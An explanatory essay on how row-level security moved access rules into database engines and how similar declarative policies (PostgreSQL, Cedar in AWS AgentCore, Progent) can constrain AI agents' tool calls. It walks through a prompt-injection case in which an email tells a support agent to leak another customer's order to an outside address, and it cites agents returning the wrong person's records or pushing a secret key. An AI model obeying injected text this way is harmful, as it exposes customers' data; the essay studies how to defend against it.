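# Row-level security in databases as a precedent for enforcing data-flow policy on AI agents outside the application

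## Background: databases, applications and agents that call tools

Row-level security is a feature of relational databases that limits which rows of a table a user may read or change. An administrator writes the rules once and stores them in the database, and the database engine (the program that holds the data and answers requests for it) applies them to the queries that reach it. Where a database lacks the feature, or its owners leave it off, programmers have to write the same restrictions into each application. *Row-level security*, Microsoft's manual page for its own version, describes the restriction logic as sitting with the data and not in a separate application tier.

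An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions step by step towards a task. Today the rules on what an agent may do with data mostly sit in its prompt or in the code around it. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), a paper by database researchers at Columbia University, argues that rules about the flow of data should move out of the application, as data validation and access control did. Each application once handled those two jobs itself, until they moved into the database system and application developers no longer had to do them. The comparison holds only in part, because a database answers queries about tables it holds, while an agent also sends emails, buys things and edits files.

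### Tables, queries and the forgotten filter

A relational database stores data in tables. PostgreSQL's *Concepts* defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns, where each column holds one type of data. For example, a hosting firm, which rents out servers, might keep all its customers' orders in a single table called `orders`. Programmers call each customer of such a shared system a tenant.

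| id | tenant | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40 |
| 2 | A | 60 |
| 3 | A | 100 |
| 4 | B | 30 |
| 5 | B | 70 |
| 6 | B | 500 |

A program reads data from the table with a query written in the language SQL. The query lists the columns and the table to read, and it may include a WHERE clause, a condition that is true or false for each row. The engine returns only the rows for which the condition is true, as PostgreSQL's *Querying a Table* explains. For example, `SELECT id, amount FROM orders WHERE tenant = 'A'` returns orders 1, 2 and 3, and without the WHERE clause it returns all six. A query can also compute a value from the rows. `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE tenant = 'A'` returns 200, and without the WHERE clause it returns 800.

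The firm's customers log in to an application, and the application logs in to the database. It usually uses one account for everybody, because it keeps a pool of open connections and reuses them across customers. Microsoft's *Building More Secure Middle-Tier Applications with Azure SQL Database using Row-Level Security* works through a sales-tracking service built this way. Queries on behalf of A and B reach the engine under the same account, which can read the whole table. Only the WHERE clause that the application's programmers add to each query keeps A from reading B's orders. Microsoft calls this practice error-prone and hard to maintain as the code changes.

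Suppose a programmer adds a "total spent" box to the account page and writes `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders`, leaving out the filter on customer. Customer A now sees 800 instead of 200. The query is valid, so nothing crashes, and with only two tenants in the table, A can subtract its own total to learn what B spends. If the page listed orders instead, A would see B's order 6. Testing may well miss the error, because a test database often holds a single tenant, in which case the right and wrong queries return the same result. *Database Row-Level Security*, an unsigned engineering guide from Backend Engineering Essentials, gives this as one reason the mistake is dangerous, and another is that it doesn't show up in logs.

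A query can also have a filter that checks the wrong thing. Suppose an order page reads a number from the web address and runs `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 4`. Nothing in the WHERE clause ties the order to the person asking, so A can see another customer's order by changing the number. Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, published a joint advisory on it in July 2023, *Preventing web application access control abuse*. They say such flaws are common and hard to prevent outside the development process, since each use is different and no standard library can supply the missing check. They cite a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files, including bank statements and mortgage documents, from one American company.

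Nobody seems to count forgotten tenant filters separately. The nearest figure is for "broken access control", a much wider category. CPO Magazine reports that this category kept first place in the 2025 OWASP Top 10, a well-known ranking of web security risks, and that 3.73% of tested applications had at least one of its 40 weaknesses.

The cause is that an application queries its database from many places in its code, and its programmers must get the check right at every one. The system described in *Blockaid* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) starts from this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that an application has 500 queries and each independently has a 99.9% chance of carrying the right check. The chance that all 500 do is about 61%, so even careful programmers would leave at least one hole about two times in five. *Blockaid* also describes checks that come after the query. Spree,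 an online-shop program, fetches an order from the database and then tests in its own code whether the user may view it. This protects orders only if every page that fetches one includes the test.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

The firm might also give its customers an AI support agent. A language model only takes in text and produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, builds its prompts and carries out the actions it requests. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses the word in this sense for the core of the company's coding agent. The harness offers the model tools, which are functions the model can request, and a tool call is a structured request to run one of them with given arguments. In Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the call consists of a tool name and a set of named values. The developer's application reads the values,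 runs the operation and sends back the result. The model never receives the function's code or a connection to the database behind it. Conventional software always runs between the request and the action, so a check can go there.

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, write the loop down in a form worth having. Let *u* be the user's request, *s* the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), and *P*ᵢ the prompt at step *i*. Then

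*P*₀ = *u* + *s*, and *P*ᵢ₊₁ = *P*ᵢ + *in*ᵢ + *out*ᵢ

where *in*ᵢ is the input the model chose for a tool at step *i*, *out*ᵢ is what the tool returned, and the plus sign means joining texts end to end. The loop stops when the model calls a special tool that hands its final answer to the user. Everything the agent has read, from whatever source, ends up in one growing text.

The hosting firm's agent has two tools. `query_orders` takes an SQL query, runs it on the `orders` table under the firm's shared account, and returns the rows. `send_email` sends a given text to a given address. The agent is helping customer A, and its system prompt includes this fact and an instruction not to disclose other customers' orders. When A asks for a total, the model should write a query with `WHERE tenant = 'A'` and report the result, 200.

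An agent's query can also omit the filter, and reviewers can't read all its queries in advance as they can a website's, because the agent writes a new one for every question. Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026) lists dynamically built queries alongside forgotten WHERE clauses as a source of leaks, and adds that an agent can pass wrongly read data to other tools. In our example, that tool is `send_email`. Cockroach Labs sells a database with row-level security, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the diagnosis follows from how agents work.

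All of this can happen without an attacker. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent for Joyce's healthcare records. The agent fails to find them and returns Jake's instead. Another agent, told to push a file to a shared code repository, pushes it with a secret key inside.

An attacker makes the problem harder. Suppose A forwards a supplier's email to the agent and asks what it means, and the email ends with an instruction to look up order 6 and send the details to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it issues two well-formed tool calls. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the data an agent reads as instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes it to the way models work in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which he wrote for the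 centre in December 2025. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it enforces no boundary between instructions and data within that text.

The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types SQL commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the user's input separately, so the engine never interprets the input as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a comparable fix, and therefore considers the comparison dangerous. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, a paper from Columbia, does draw the comparison but reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that syntax-level fixes suffice for SQL because a well-defined parser reads it, whereas a model's behaviour is opaque and probabilistic.

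An instruction in a prompt therefore can't guarantee what the model will do. The sentence about other customers' orders reaches the model in the same stream of text as the supplier's email, and it only makes some outputs more likely than others. Better wording and training can raise the rate of compliance, perhaps by a lot, and a high rate is enough for many purposes. But the expression `tenant = 'A'` is always false for row 6, whatever anyone writes in an email, and that difference matters for rules where a single failure would do serious harm. For this reason, David C advises designers to put most of their effort into deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and less into keeping malicious text away from the model.

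### Policy, decision and enforcement

Discussions of "guardrails" often fail to distinguish between stating a policy, applying it to a particular request, and enforcing the decision. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey that security engineers still cite, Saltzer and Schroeder imagine a wall around each object worth protecting, with a door and a guard. The guard needs to know who has permission to enter, and visitors need a reliable way to identify themselves. The list of permitted visitors is the policy, and the guard makes a decision by checking a visitor against the list. The wall enforces that decision by preventing a visitor who is turned away from getting in another way.

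Blockaid, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, separates policy, decision and enforcement unusually cleanly. It sits between a web application and its database. Its policy is a set of SQL queries that together define what a given user may see. In a calendar application, for example, one of these queries covers the user's own attendance records. A decision function takes the current user, the new query, and the earlier queries and answers from the same web request, and returns "allow" or "block". Blockaid enforces the decision by forwarding an allowed query unchanged or returning an error to the application if the query is blocked.

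Neither of the hosting firm's two arrangements separates decision from enforcement. On the website with hand-written filters, the policy need not be written down anywhere, and each of the scattered WHERE clauses is its own copy of policy, decision and enforcement. The prompted agent is better in one way, because somebody has written the rule down in English. But the model both decides whether a call is allowed and enforces that decision by not making the call, so anyone who confuses the model defeats both. The remedy discussed here is an enforcement layer, a component outside the application or agent that checks each request and can stop or alter it.

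Enforcing a policy outside the application does not make the policy correct. If a policy gave tenant A access to tenant B's rows, the database would consistently show B's orders to A. A correct decision also doesn't help if it comes too late, as when a monitor flags the email about order 6 after it has been sent.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out two design principles that any such layer has to meet. One of them, complete mediation, requires every access to pass the check, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of saving time by reusing old decisions, because permissions may have changed. Even with a flawless check on `query_orders`, the hosting firm would violate this principle if a developer later added a third tool that read the same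 table without going through that check.

Default deny means refusing whatever no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "fail-safe defaults" and credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that it makes mistakes easier to detect. If a designer leaves something out of a list of what people may do, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and somebody fixes the list. An omission from a list of what people may not do lets access through, and in normal use nobody notices. Forgetting a WHERE clause is a mistake of the second kind, because the shared account can read everything and each filter restricts that access. Almost half a century after the survey, the 2023 advisory from ACSC and its American partners still had to recommend both principles to web developers.

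A row policy is a true-or-false expression attached to a table and tested on each row. If a policy on `orders` required each row's tenant to equal the current customer, the support agent's `query_orders` would return at most orders 1, 2 and 3, whatever query the model wrote and whatever email it had just read. A prompt cannot guarantee this limit. However, the policy needs to know who the current customer is, and the shared account does not supply that. The support agent also writes its own queries. At the feature's launch, Microsoft's *Limiting access to data using row level security* (2016) described row-level security as meant for settings where a middle-tier application controls which queries a user can run, because people free to write their own may be able to infer that hidden rows exist.

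The `send_email` tool has no rows to filter. The agent may be allowed to read order 3 and then email it to a stranger, and a rule about reading `orders` will not prevent that. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) makes the general point that databases control who may access data, but an agent with legitimate access can still misuse it. Newer proposals for data-flow rules aim to fill this gap. Which features of row-level security can govern what this agent does?

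## How access rules moved from application code into the database engine

In the mid-1970s, two research groups worked out how a relational database could control which rows each user may see. INGRES, built at the University of California, Berkeley, added a condition to each query before running it. System R, built at IBM's San Jose laboratory, gave users named, restricted versions of the tables to query instead. Commercial databases took their basic permissions from IBM, and in 1999 Oracle adopted a method close to Berkeley's. The Columbia group's argument about agents draws on this history, including the fact that a few parts of access control never moved into the database engine.

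### INGRES: adding a condition to the query

Stonebraker and Wong, in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, set out the INGRES scheme in 1974. Their examples use a small table of employees:

| name | manager | salary | department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Baker | 12,000 | candy |
| Baker | Harding | 20,000 | admin |
| Evans | Todd | 14,000 | candy |
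| Harding | none | 40,000 | admin |
| Jones | Johnson | 15,000 | toy |
| Smith | Jones | 10,000 | toy |

Smith may see only his own row, and he asks for Jones's salary. INGRES had its own query language, but in SQL his request would be

`SELECT salary FROM employee WHERE name = 'JONES'`

and INGRES would run

`SELECT salary FROM employee WHERE name = 'JONES' AND name = 'SMITH'`

No row satisfies both conditions, so Smith gets an empty result. In this technique, called query rewriting, the system changes a submitted query to comply with the policy before running it.

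The general method needs a list of permissions for each user, which an administrator maintains. Each permission names a command (such as reading), a set of columns and a condition on the rows. INGRES then works through the row variables in the user's query. A row variable stands for a row of some table, and a query that compares employees with their managers needs two of them, both ranging over `employee`. For each variable, INGRES does the following:

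1. If the variable ranges over a workspace, a table that holds results the user has already obtained, INGRES leaves it alone.
2. It collects every column that the query uses with this variable, whether in the output or in a condition. Call this set *S*.
3. It finds the user's permissions for the same command whose columns include all of *S*. If one of these has a column list that contains another's whole list, INGRES drops the one with the longer list.
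4. It joins the conditions of the remaining permissions with OR, and attaches the result to the query's own condition with AND.

If *Q* is the query's condition and *Q*₁ to *Q*ⱼ are the conditions of the permissions, then *Q* becomes

*Q* ∧ (*Q*₁ ∨ *Q*₂ ∨ … ∨ *Q*ⱼ)

The AND means that rewriting can only narrow a query, and the OR means that an extra permission widens what the user may see. Byun's (2004) seminar slides, *Access Control by Query Modification*, describe the algorithm with AND in both places, which would make every additional permission shrink the user's access. Stonebraker and Wong don't discuss what happens if no permission covers *S*. By convention in logic, an OR with no terms is false, which would give default deny.

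Jones has a more complicated set of permissions. He may see everyone's salary and manager in queries that don't use names or departments. He may see the name, department and manager of everyone but Baker in queries that don't use salaries. And he may see the names, salaries and managers of employees who earn more than their managers. If he asks for a plain list of salaries, the permission on salaries and managers covers the query and has no condition, so the query runs unchanged. If he asks for Adams's salary, *S* contains both name and salary. Only the permission about people who earn more than their managers covers both columns, and Adams earns less than Baker, so Jones gets nothing. If INGRES checked only the output columns, Jones could look up any colleague's salary by name.

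The method can also return less than a user is entitled to. Suppose, unlike in the table above, that Ann earns 50,000, her manager Bob earns 40,000, and Bob's manager Carol earns 60,000. Jones is entitled to see Ann's name and salary because she earns more than Bob. But if he asks which employees earn more than their managers, Ann is missing from the answer. His query has one variable for the employee and one for the manager, and INGRES attaches the condition to both, so Bob must also earn more than Carol, which he doesn't. This is Example 3.6 in the paper, with names added. Jones can get the full list by asking only for names and salaries, since INGRES then adds the comparison with the manager itself. The rewriting keeps forbidden rows out, but two ways of asking for the same permitted fact can give different answers. Stonebraker and Wong knew this, but a repair would have to consider every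 way of matching the variables in the query to those in the permission, and they judged that it wasn't worth the complexity.

Stonebraker and Wong compared their approach with a proposal from CODASYL, an industry committee that wrote database standards. It put procedure calls into the access paths, the routes by which the engine fetches stored records, to check the user's privileges. Stonebraker and Wong objected that this meant a check at every call and made complicated rules such as Jones's hard to enforce. A procedure that inspects one employee's record doesn't have the manager's salary available. Their own method rewrites the query once, in the query language, so the rest of the engine doesn't have to handle protection. They expected negligible overhead in most cases, because an extra condition usually leaves the engine's sequence of steps unchanged and sometimes lets it use an index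 it would otherwise have skipped. They expected slower queries where a permission's condition contained an OR or brought in a second row variable. They based these expectations on how the engine breaks up queries and gave no timings.

### System R: permission to use a view

*Views, Authorization, and Locking in a Relational Data Base System* (Chamberlin, Gray and Traiger, 1974) bases authorization on views. A view is a named, stored query that people use like a table, and its contents change whenever the underlying tables change. Each user can access the database only through their own catalogue of tables and views.

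In System R, an example view called `MY_DEPT` contains the employees whose manager is `USER`, a variable that the system fills in from the profile of whoever is running the program. If a manager called Smith tells the system to delete everyone in `MY_DEPT` who earns over 15,000, the system translates this into a deletion from the employee table with the added condition that the manager is Smith, so other managers' employees are unaffected. System R therefore rewrites queries, as INGRES does, but an INGRES user names the real table and gets a restricted answer, whereas a System R user has to name the view. A program that tries to read outside its view gets an empty set, and one that tries to write outside it gets an error.

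Griffiths and Wade (1976) described commands for granting and revoking permissions on tables and views in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*. The person who creates a table holds every privilege on it and can GRANT any of them to others, with or without the right to pass them on. To share only some rows, the creator defines a view and grants access to it, and the recipient can query the view without any access to the underlying table. The system records each grant in a table, with the grantor and a timestamp, and uses these records to determine which privileges remain after a revocation. Suppose B grants X the right to delete rows at time 20, X grants it to Y at time 25, and C grants it to X at time 30. If B then revokes its grant, X keeps the right through C, but Y loses it because, without B's grant, X had no right to pass on at time 25.

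*Access Control for Databases* (Bertino, Ghinita and Kamra, 2010) traces both the permission systems of today's commercial relational databases and the SQL standard's GRANT and REVOKE commands to this design. Permissions on whole tables therefore moved into the engine early, but rules about rows moved later, largely because views are an awkward way to write them.

A view like `MY_DEPT` works well when the database can identify the user and the same rule applies to everyone. If employees, managers and auditors need different rules, each rule needs its own view and every program has to pick the right one. Byun, summarising work by Rizvi and colleagues, gives this as the reason to let everyone query the underlying tables, since programmers must otherwise write the interface differently for different users. The hosting firm from the earlier example has a further problem. Its application logs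 in under one account, so `USER` has the same value for every customer, and the firm would need a separate view of each table for each tenant. With 1,000 tenants and 20 tables, that makes 20,000 views, any of which may need updating when somebody adds a column. The shared account can also still read `orders` directly, so a programmer who queries the table instead of the view bypasses the filter. When Microsoft introduced its own alternative in 2016, it criticised views as decentralised, prone to runtime errors and hard to maintain through application upgrades.

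### Row rules in commercial products

Oracle brought query rewriting to a major product with Oracle8i. *Getting to Know Oracle8i* (Baylis and Lane, 1999), which introduced release 8.1.5 in February of that year, presented one group of features as building row-level security into the database, "rather than leaving it at the application level".

In Oracle, the administrator writes a function and attaches it to a table. When a query mentions the table, the server calls the function, which returns a condition for the current user as text. The server then treats the table as a temporary view of the rows that satisfy this condition. Oracle in effect combined the two designs of the 1970s, because users name the real table, as in INGRES, and the server restricts the rows through a view.

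Oracle's reference manual for the same release gives the example of a personnel system. The function returns a condition that limits ordinary employees to their own records and managers to the people on a list tied to their security profile. For anyone else it returns `1=2`, which is false for every row. Access was denied by default only if the function's author included such a branch. A function could also open the whole table by returning a blank string, which adds no condition, as the administrator's branch does in Byun's example of an Oracle function.

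By release 8.1.6, Oracle was calling the combination of these functions with trusted session values a "virtual private database". Enterprise Systems Journal's *Oracle Beefs Up Data Security, Cuts Prices* (2000) gives the sales argument. A company that runs an online exchange may have thousands of suppliers, each of which should see only its own purchase orders. The company can create a separate database for each supplier, or keep one database and let the engine separate the suppliers. Hosting firms face the same choice.

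IBM's DB2 took its approach to row rules from military security. Under mandatory access control, predefined classifications of people and data determine who may see what, and even a table's creator can't grant exceptions. Rjaibi's *Overview of Label-Based Access Control (LBAC) in DB2 for LUW* (2006) presented DB2's version, which puts labels on rows and columns. Only users cleared for SECRET or above can read a row labelled SECRET. According to the magazine Dr. Dobb's, DB2 9 introduced the feature together with a separate security administrator, because ordinary database administrators could otherwise read the sensitive data they looked after. Labels can only restrict access, so a user without permission to read a table can't read any of its rows, whatever their labels, as IBM's *Label-based access control (LBAC) overview* explains. In the mainframe edition, the engine compares each row's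 label with the user's as it reaches the row, according to IBM's *Use of multilevel security to control access*. This is closer to CODASYL's checks on the way to the data than to rewriting the query. IBM later added row permissions and column masks to DB2 for i, which it documents for version 7.2 of the IBM i operating system.

Another two widely used databases gained row-level security in 2016. PostgreSQL, which is free, added it in version 9.5, released on 7 January (PostgreSQL Global Development Group, *PostgreSQL 9.5 Press Kit*, 2016). Administrators write policies that filter which rows a user may view or update. Microsoft added row-level security in SQL Server 2016, according to its documentation, with two kinds of rule. Filter predicates silently leave rows out of what a user can read, update or delete. Block predicates stop forbidden writes with an error, for instance when a sales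 representative tries to add a customer under a colleague's name. Chamberlin and his colleagues had made almost the same distinction between reads and writes in 1974.

### Why the rules moved, and which ones stayed

Oracle's main argument for moving access rules into the database was that users can bypass checks in application code. A check in the personnel application doesn't restrict an employee who uses SQL*Plus, Oracle's tool for typing queries directly. Oracle also points out that an organisation that buys a new report-writing tool must build the same restrictions again in that tool, and pay again. Those copies can become inconsistent, whereas *Oracle in a Nutshell* (Greenwald and Kreines, 2002) notes that a rule in the database applies consistently across all applications. Microsoft adds that a company often can't change the application because it bought the software from somebody else.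 The PostgreSQL developers stress resistance to SQL injection, because an attacker who tampers with the application's query still gets only the rows that the policy allows.

These vendors are describing their own products, and they offer a structural argument without counting leaks before and after. The argument is still good, and its point about bypass applies especially to agents. Oracle distinguishes ready-made applications, which limit users to planned actions, from ad hoc tools, which let users submit any statement they like. The hosting firm's support agent works like an ad hoc tool, so there is no application code where a programmer could have put the filter.

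Many access rules still stayed in application code. Oracle conceded that its features were of little use to applications with a shared database account like the hosting firm's, a design it called the "One Big Application User" model. Those applications had to keep enforcing the rules themselves. Vendors later offered ways to pass the user's identity to the database, but a company has to set them up. The web applications examined in the 2022 Blockaid paper still relied on hand-written checks, six years after PostgreSQL and SQL Server gained row policies.

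Workflow rules also mostly stayed in application code. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers and colleagues give the example of a new user account that starts as "Created" and may become "Verified" only after the person confirms an email address. Such a rule has to consider both the old value and the new one. Developers usually write these rules into the application, where they take effort and miss edge cases, or into triggers, which are procedures that the database runs when data changes. Summers and colleagues consider triggers heavyweight and hard to reason about. Oracle's 8.1.6 guide recommended taking away the user's right to update the table and granting the right to run a stored procedure that makes the update properly. This compromise puts the workflow code inside the database but doesn't turn it into a declared rule.

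The designers of the 1970s also deliberately left out what happens to data after someone reads it. In INGRES, the first step of the algorithm exempts the user's workspace, on the grounds that it contains only data the user was allowed to see. Griffiths and Wade state that they don't try to stop authorised users or programs from copying information to unauthorised people. That was a reasonable limit for a database of the time, but such controls wouldn't stop an agent that is allowed to read order 3 from emailing it to a stranger.

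### The argument from precedent

In December 2025 Summers, Mohammed and Wu drew a lesson from this history in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*. Laid out as premises, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Data validation and access control moved from applications into the database system, to the benefit of application developers.
2. Rules on what agents may do with data are now where those rules once were. Each agent workflow enforces them in its own ad hoc way.
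3. Better models and human approval won't close the gap. Models will probably never be perfect, and people who must approve every action get tired of the requests.
4. The systems that agents use can track how data flows through them, and can check rules against it at a tolerable cost.

Therefore those systems should enforce data-flow rules themselves, and administrators should write the rules once for every agent that runs on top.

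The history supports the premise that the rules moved, though access control moved only where somebody switched it on. Validation is a clearer example. Bertino and colleagues explain that when a user tries to change data, the database's access control mechanism verifies that the user may do so, and a separate subsystem verifies that the new data meets stated conditions. The benefit to developers is plausible for the reasons Oracle and Microsoft gave. The claim that agent rules are in a similar state today fits the hosting firm, whose only protection against disclosure is a sentence in a prompt. The point that models will never be perfect matters for rules that can't tolerate a single failure.

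It is doubtful that the systems can track the flows, and the database precedent doesn't help with that premise. It shows that engineers can move a kind of rule out of applications, but not that the conditions that made the move work are present again. In the database case, all the data sat behind one engine, and every request arrived in one language. Bertino and colleagues credit the relational model's declarative nature, in which users state what they want and not how to fetch it, with making declarative policy languages possible. INGRES could add a condition to Smith's query because the query described a set of rows, and a smaller set of rows is still a sensible answer. A call to `send_email` describes an action. An enforcement layer can refuse the call or hold it for approval, but a condition such as `AND name = 'SMITH'` has no meaning when added to an email.

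An agent also works across several systems that track different things. Databases track data, operating systems track processes, networks track packets and agent frameworks track tokens. Summers and colleagues list these mismatches and call bridging them the central challenge. They also ask how to handle tools that track data flow badly or not at all. They have built an early version inside a database, where the conditions hold, and present the rest as a research agenda. So the argument is strongest for agent work that most resembles the original precedent, such as `query_orders`, and weaker for `send_email`.

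Mandatory access control is a less encouraging precedent from the same history. Bertino and colleagues name the major drawback of ordinary database permissions as their inability to control how information spreads after an authorised person has read it. An attacker can exploit this with a Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden function that misuses the authority of whoever runs it. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position. Mandatory access control was designed to address this problem, and vendors built products around it. The early models were rigid and suited mainly to closed military settings, and the companies stopped making the products in the early 1990s for lack of customers. Vendors tried again in the 2000s, when civilian demand appeared, and Oracle's labelled database was much more flexible than its predecessors. Rules about who may read a row found a mass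 market once the internet put thousands of suppliers into one database, but it has been harder to sell rules about where data may go afterwards, which are the ones Summers, Mohammed and Wu want to move out of the application.

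## Policies written as declarations

Suppose the hosting firm handles orders above 400 by hand and doesn't want its website or support agent to show or create them. A programmer could write this rule as an `if` statement that runs before the application saves or displays an order, but it would protect only the pages that contain it. A database trigger would cover every program that writes to `orders`, but PostgreSQL has no triggers for reads. A trigger is also a program that can alter the row or write to other tables, and an auditor has to read its code to find out what rule it enforces. An instruction in the agent's prompt would state the rule without code, but only the model would apply it.

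A declarative policy states what must hold, here `amount <= 400`, and the system determines when and how to test it. Because the policy contains no steps, the engine can combine it with other conditions, and analysis software can compare it with other rules. The distinction between declarative and procedural policies is not always clear, since a PostgreSQL policy may call a function, and Oracle's row rules of 1999 were functions that produced conditions.

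### A row policy in PostgreSQL

The owner of a table first switches row-level security on, and from then on the engine refuses everything that no policy allows. The command CREATE POLICY adds a rule:

```
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR ALL TO web_app
  USING (tenant = current_setting('app.tenant'))
  WITH CHECK (tenant = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

Here `web_app` is the firm's shared account, and `current_setting` reads a value, such as `A`, that the application has attached to its connection. The engine tests the USING expression on existing rows and the WITH CHECK expression on rows that a command would add or change. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE_POLICY*, a row is visible if USING is true for it, but if USING is false or null (SQL's marker for a missing value), the engine omits the row without an error. If WITH CHECK is false or null for any new row, the whole command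 fails with an error. The last line above is optional because, in a policy for all commands or for updates, the engine uses the USING expression for both tests if WITH CHECK is omitted.

FOR limits a policy to one command. A policy for SELECT or DELETE has only a USING expression, because those commands create no new row, and a policy for INSERT has only WITH CHECK. An UPDATE policy can have both. TO lists the roles (database accounts or groups of them) that the policy covers. Without it, the policy covers all roles.

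PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* applies these parts to a table of user accounts. Everyone may see every row, but ordinary users may update only their own, and may set their login shell only to one of five listed programs. When Alice tries to rename the administrator, the USING expression hides that row from her update, so the command changes nothing. When she sets her own shell to a program outside the list, WITH CHECK fails and she gets an error.

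Neither the USING nor the WITH CHECK expression in a PostgreSQL policy can compare a row's old value with its new one, which limits how well policies can enforce workflow rules. A single policy with `USING (status = 'Created')` and `WITH CHECK (status = 'Verified')` allows only the change from `Created` to `Verified`. But if the owner adds a policy of the same form that lets `Suspended` become `Closed`, an account can also go straight from `Created` to `Closed`, because PostgreSQL accepts an old row that passes either USING expression and a new row that passes either WITH CHECK expression.

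PostgreSQL stores policies in a system catalogue table, `pg_policy`, so an auditor can list every rule with a query. Only a table's owner may add policies to it or switch its row-level security on and off. Switching it off leaves the policies in the catalogue, but the engine ignores them. The website and the agent should therefore log in under an account that doesn't own `orders`, especially as owners are normally exempt from row policies.

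### Combining policies

PostgreSQL has permissive policies, which grant access to rows, and restrictive policies, which narrow it. If *P*₁ to *P*ₘ are the permissive expressions that apply to a command and *R*₁ to *R*ₙ the restrictive ones, the engine allows a row when

(*P*₁ ∨ … ∨ *P*ₘ) ∧ *R*₁ ∧ … ∧ *R*ₙ

is true. At least one permissive policy must hold, and every restrictive policy must hold. With no permissive policy, the engine allows nothing, however many restrictive ones there are. An update that also reads the table, for instance in a WHERE clause, has to satisfy this formula for SELECT policies and again for UPDATE policies.

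Policies are permissive unless the author specifies otherwise, so `own_orders` is permissive. The firm's cap on amounts is restrictive:

```
CREATE POLICY amount_cap ON orders AS RESTRICTIVE
  USING (amount <= 400);
```

When customer B reads the table, the two policies give these results:

| id | tenant | amount | `own_orders` | `amount_cap` | B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40 | false | true | no |
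| 2 | A | 60 | false | true | no |
| 3 | A | 100 | false | true | no |
| 4 | B | 30 | true | true | yes |
| 5 | B | 70 | true | true | yes |
| 6 | B | 500 | true | false | no |

B's total comes to 100, where without the cap it would be 600. Customer A still sees orders 1, 2 and 3.

If A's session tries to insert an order of 350 for tenant A, the order satisfies both policies and the engine stores it. An order of 450 for tenant A exceeds the cap and causes an error, as does an order of 50 for tenant B, which violates the tenant rule. If one command inserts both the 350 and 450 orders, the engine stores neither. Certain triggers run before the policy check, so if one of them reduced 450 to 400, the insert would succeed.

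Under the combination rule, omitting the words `AS RESTRICTIVE` from `amount_cap` turns the cap into another way to gain access. Customers can then see any order that belongs to them or has an amount of at most 400. A sees every order except number 6, and B sees all six. A policy meant to tighten access has opened most of the table, and the database accepts the command without a warning. The opposite mistake, dropping `own_orders` and keeping the restrictive cap, hides every row from every customer, so someone would report it within minutes.

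### The same structure for tool calls

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, can apply rules of this kind. Its AgentCore Gateway component passes tool calls from the agent to the tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced on 3 March that customers could attach rules to the gateway. Security and compliance teams can write these rules without changing the agent's code.

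The rules are written in Cedar, AWS's open-source authorisation language. Each has an effect, `permit` or `forbid`, and a scope: the principal (who is asking), the action (here, which tool) and the resource (here, which gateway). A rule may also have a condition after `when` or an exception after `unless`. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway allows a call if at least one `permit` matches and no `forbid` does. If nothing matches, it refuses the call.

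Cedar uses PostgreSQL's formula with each restrictive condition negated. The restrictive policy `amount <= 400` becomes a rule that forbids a call when the amount is over 400. Cedar requires the author to write `permit` or `forbid` in every policy, so neither applies by default if the author forgets to choose.

A rule for the support agent's `send_email` tool might let it write only to the customer it is serving:

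```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Support___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/support"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("email") &&
  context.input.to == principal.getTag("email")
};
```

The long string in the third line of the scope, shortened here, identifies the gateway. `context.input.to` is the address that the model put into the call, and the tag `email` comes from the customer's login token, a signed record that the model can't alter. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a May 2026 article by two AWS engineers, emphasises this difference between facts from the token and arguments from the model. If a supplier's email tricks the agent into writing to an outside address, no `permit` matches and the gateway refuses the call. The gateway also omits tools that the rules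 would always refuse from the list it gives the agent, so the model isn't told that they exist.

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, is a research system with a similar design. A Progent rule consists of an effect (`allow` or `forbid`), the name of a tool and conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare values, measure the length of a list or match a text pattern. The email rule would be

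`allow send_email when { to == "owner@a.example" }`

Each rule also has a fallback for refused calls, which can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message so the model can try something else. Progent checks `forbid` rules before `allow` rules and blocks any call that matches neither, so it combines rules as Cedar does. But its conditions can refer only to arguments and fixed values, not to the current user. The address therefore has to appear in the rule itself, and a language model writes a new policy for each task.

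The model may also propose changes as the agent learns more, and Progent limits what a manipulated model could achieve this way. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true, searches for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. If one exists, the change needs approval. An update that restricts chat messages to the recipient `alice` takes effect at once, whereas one that adds `send_email` has to wait.

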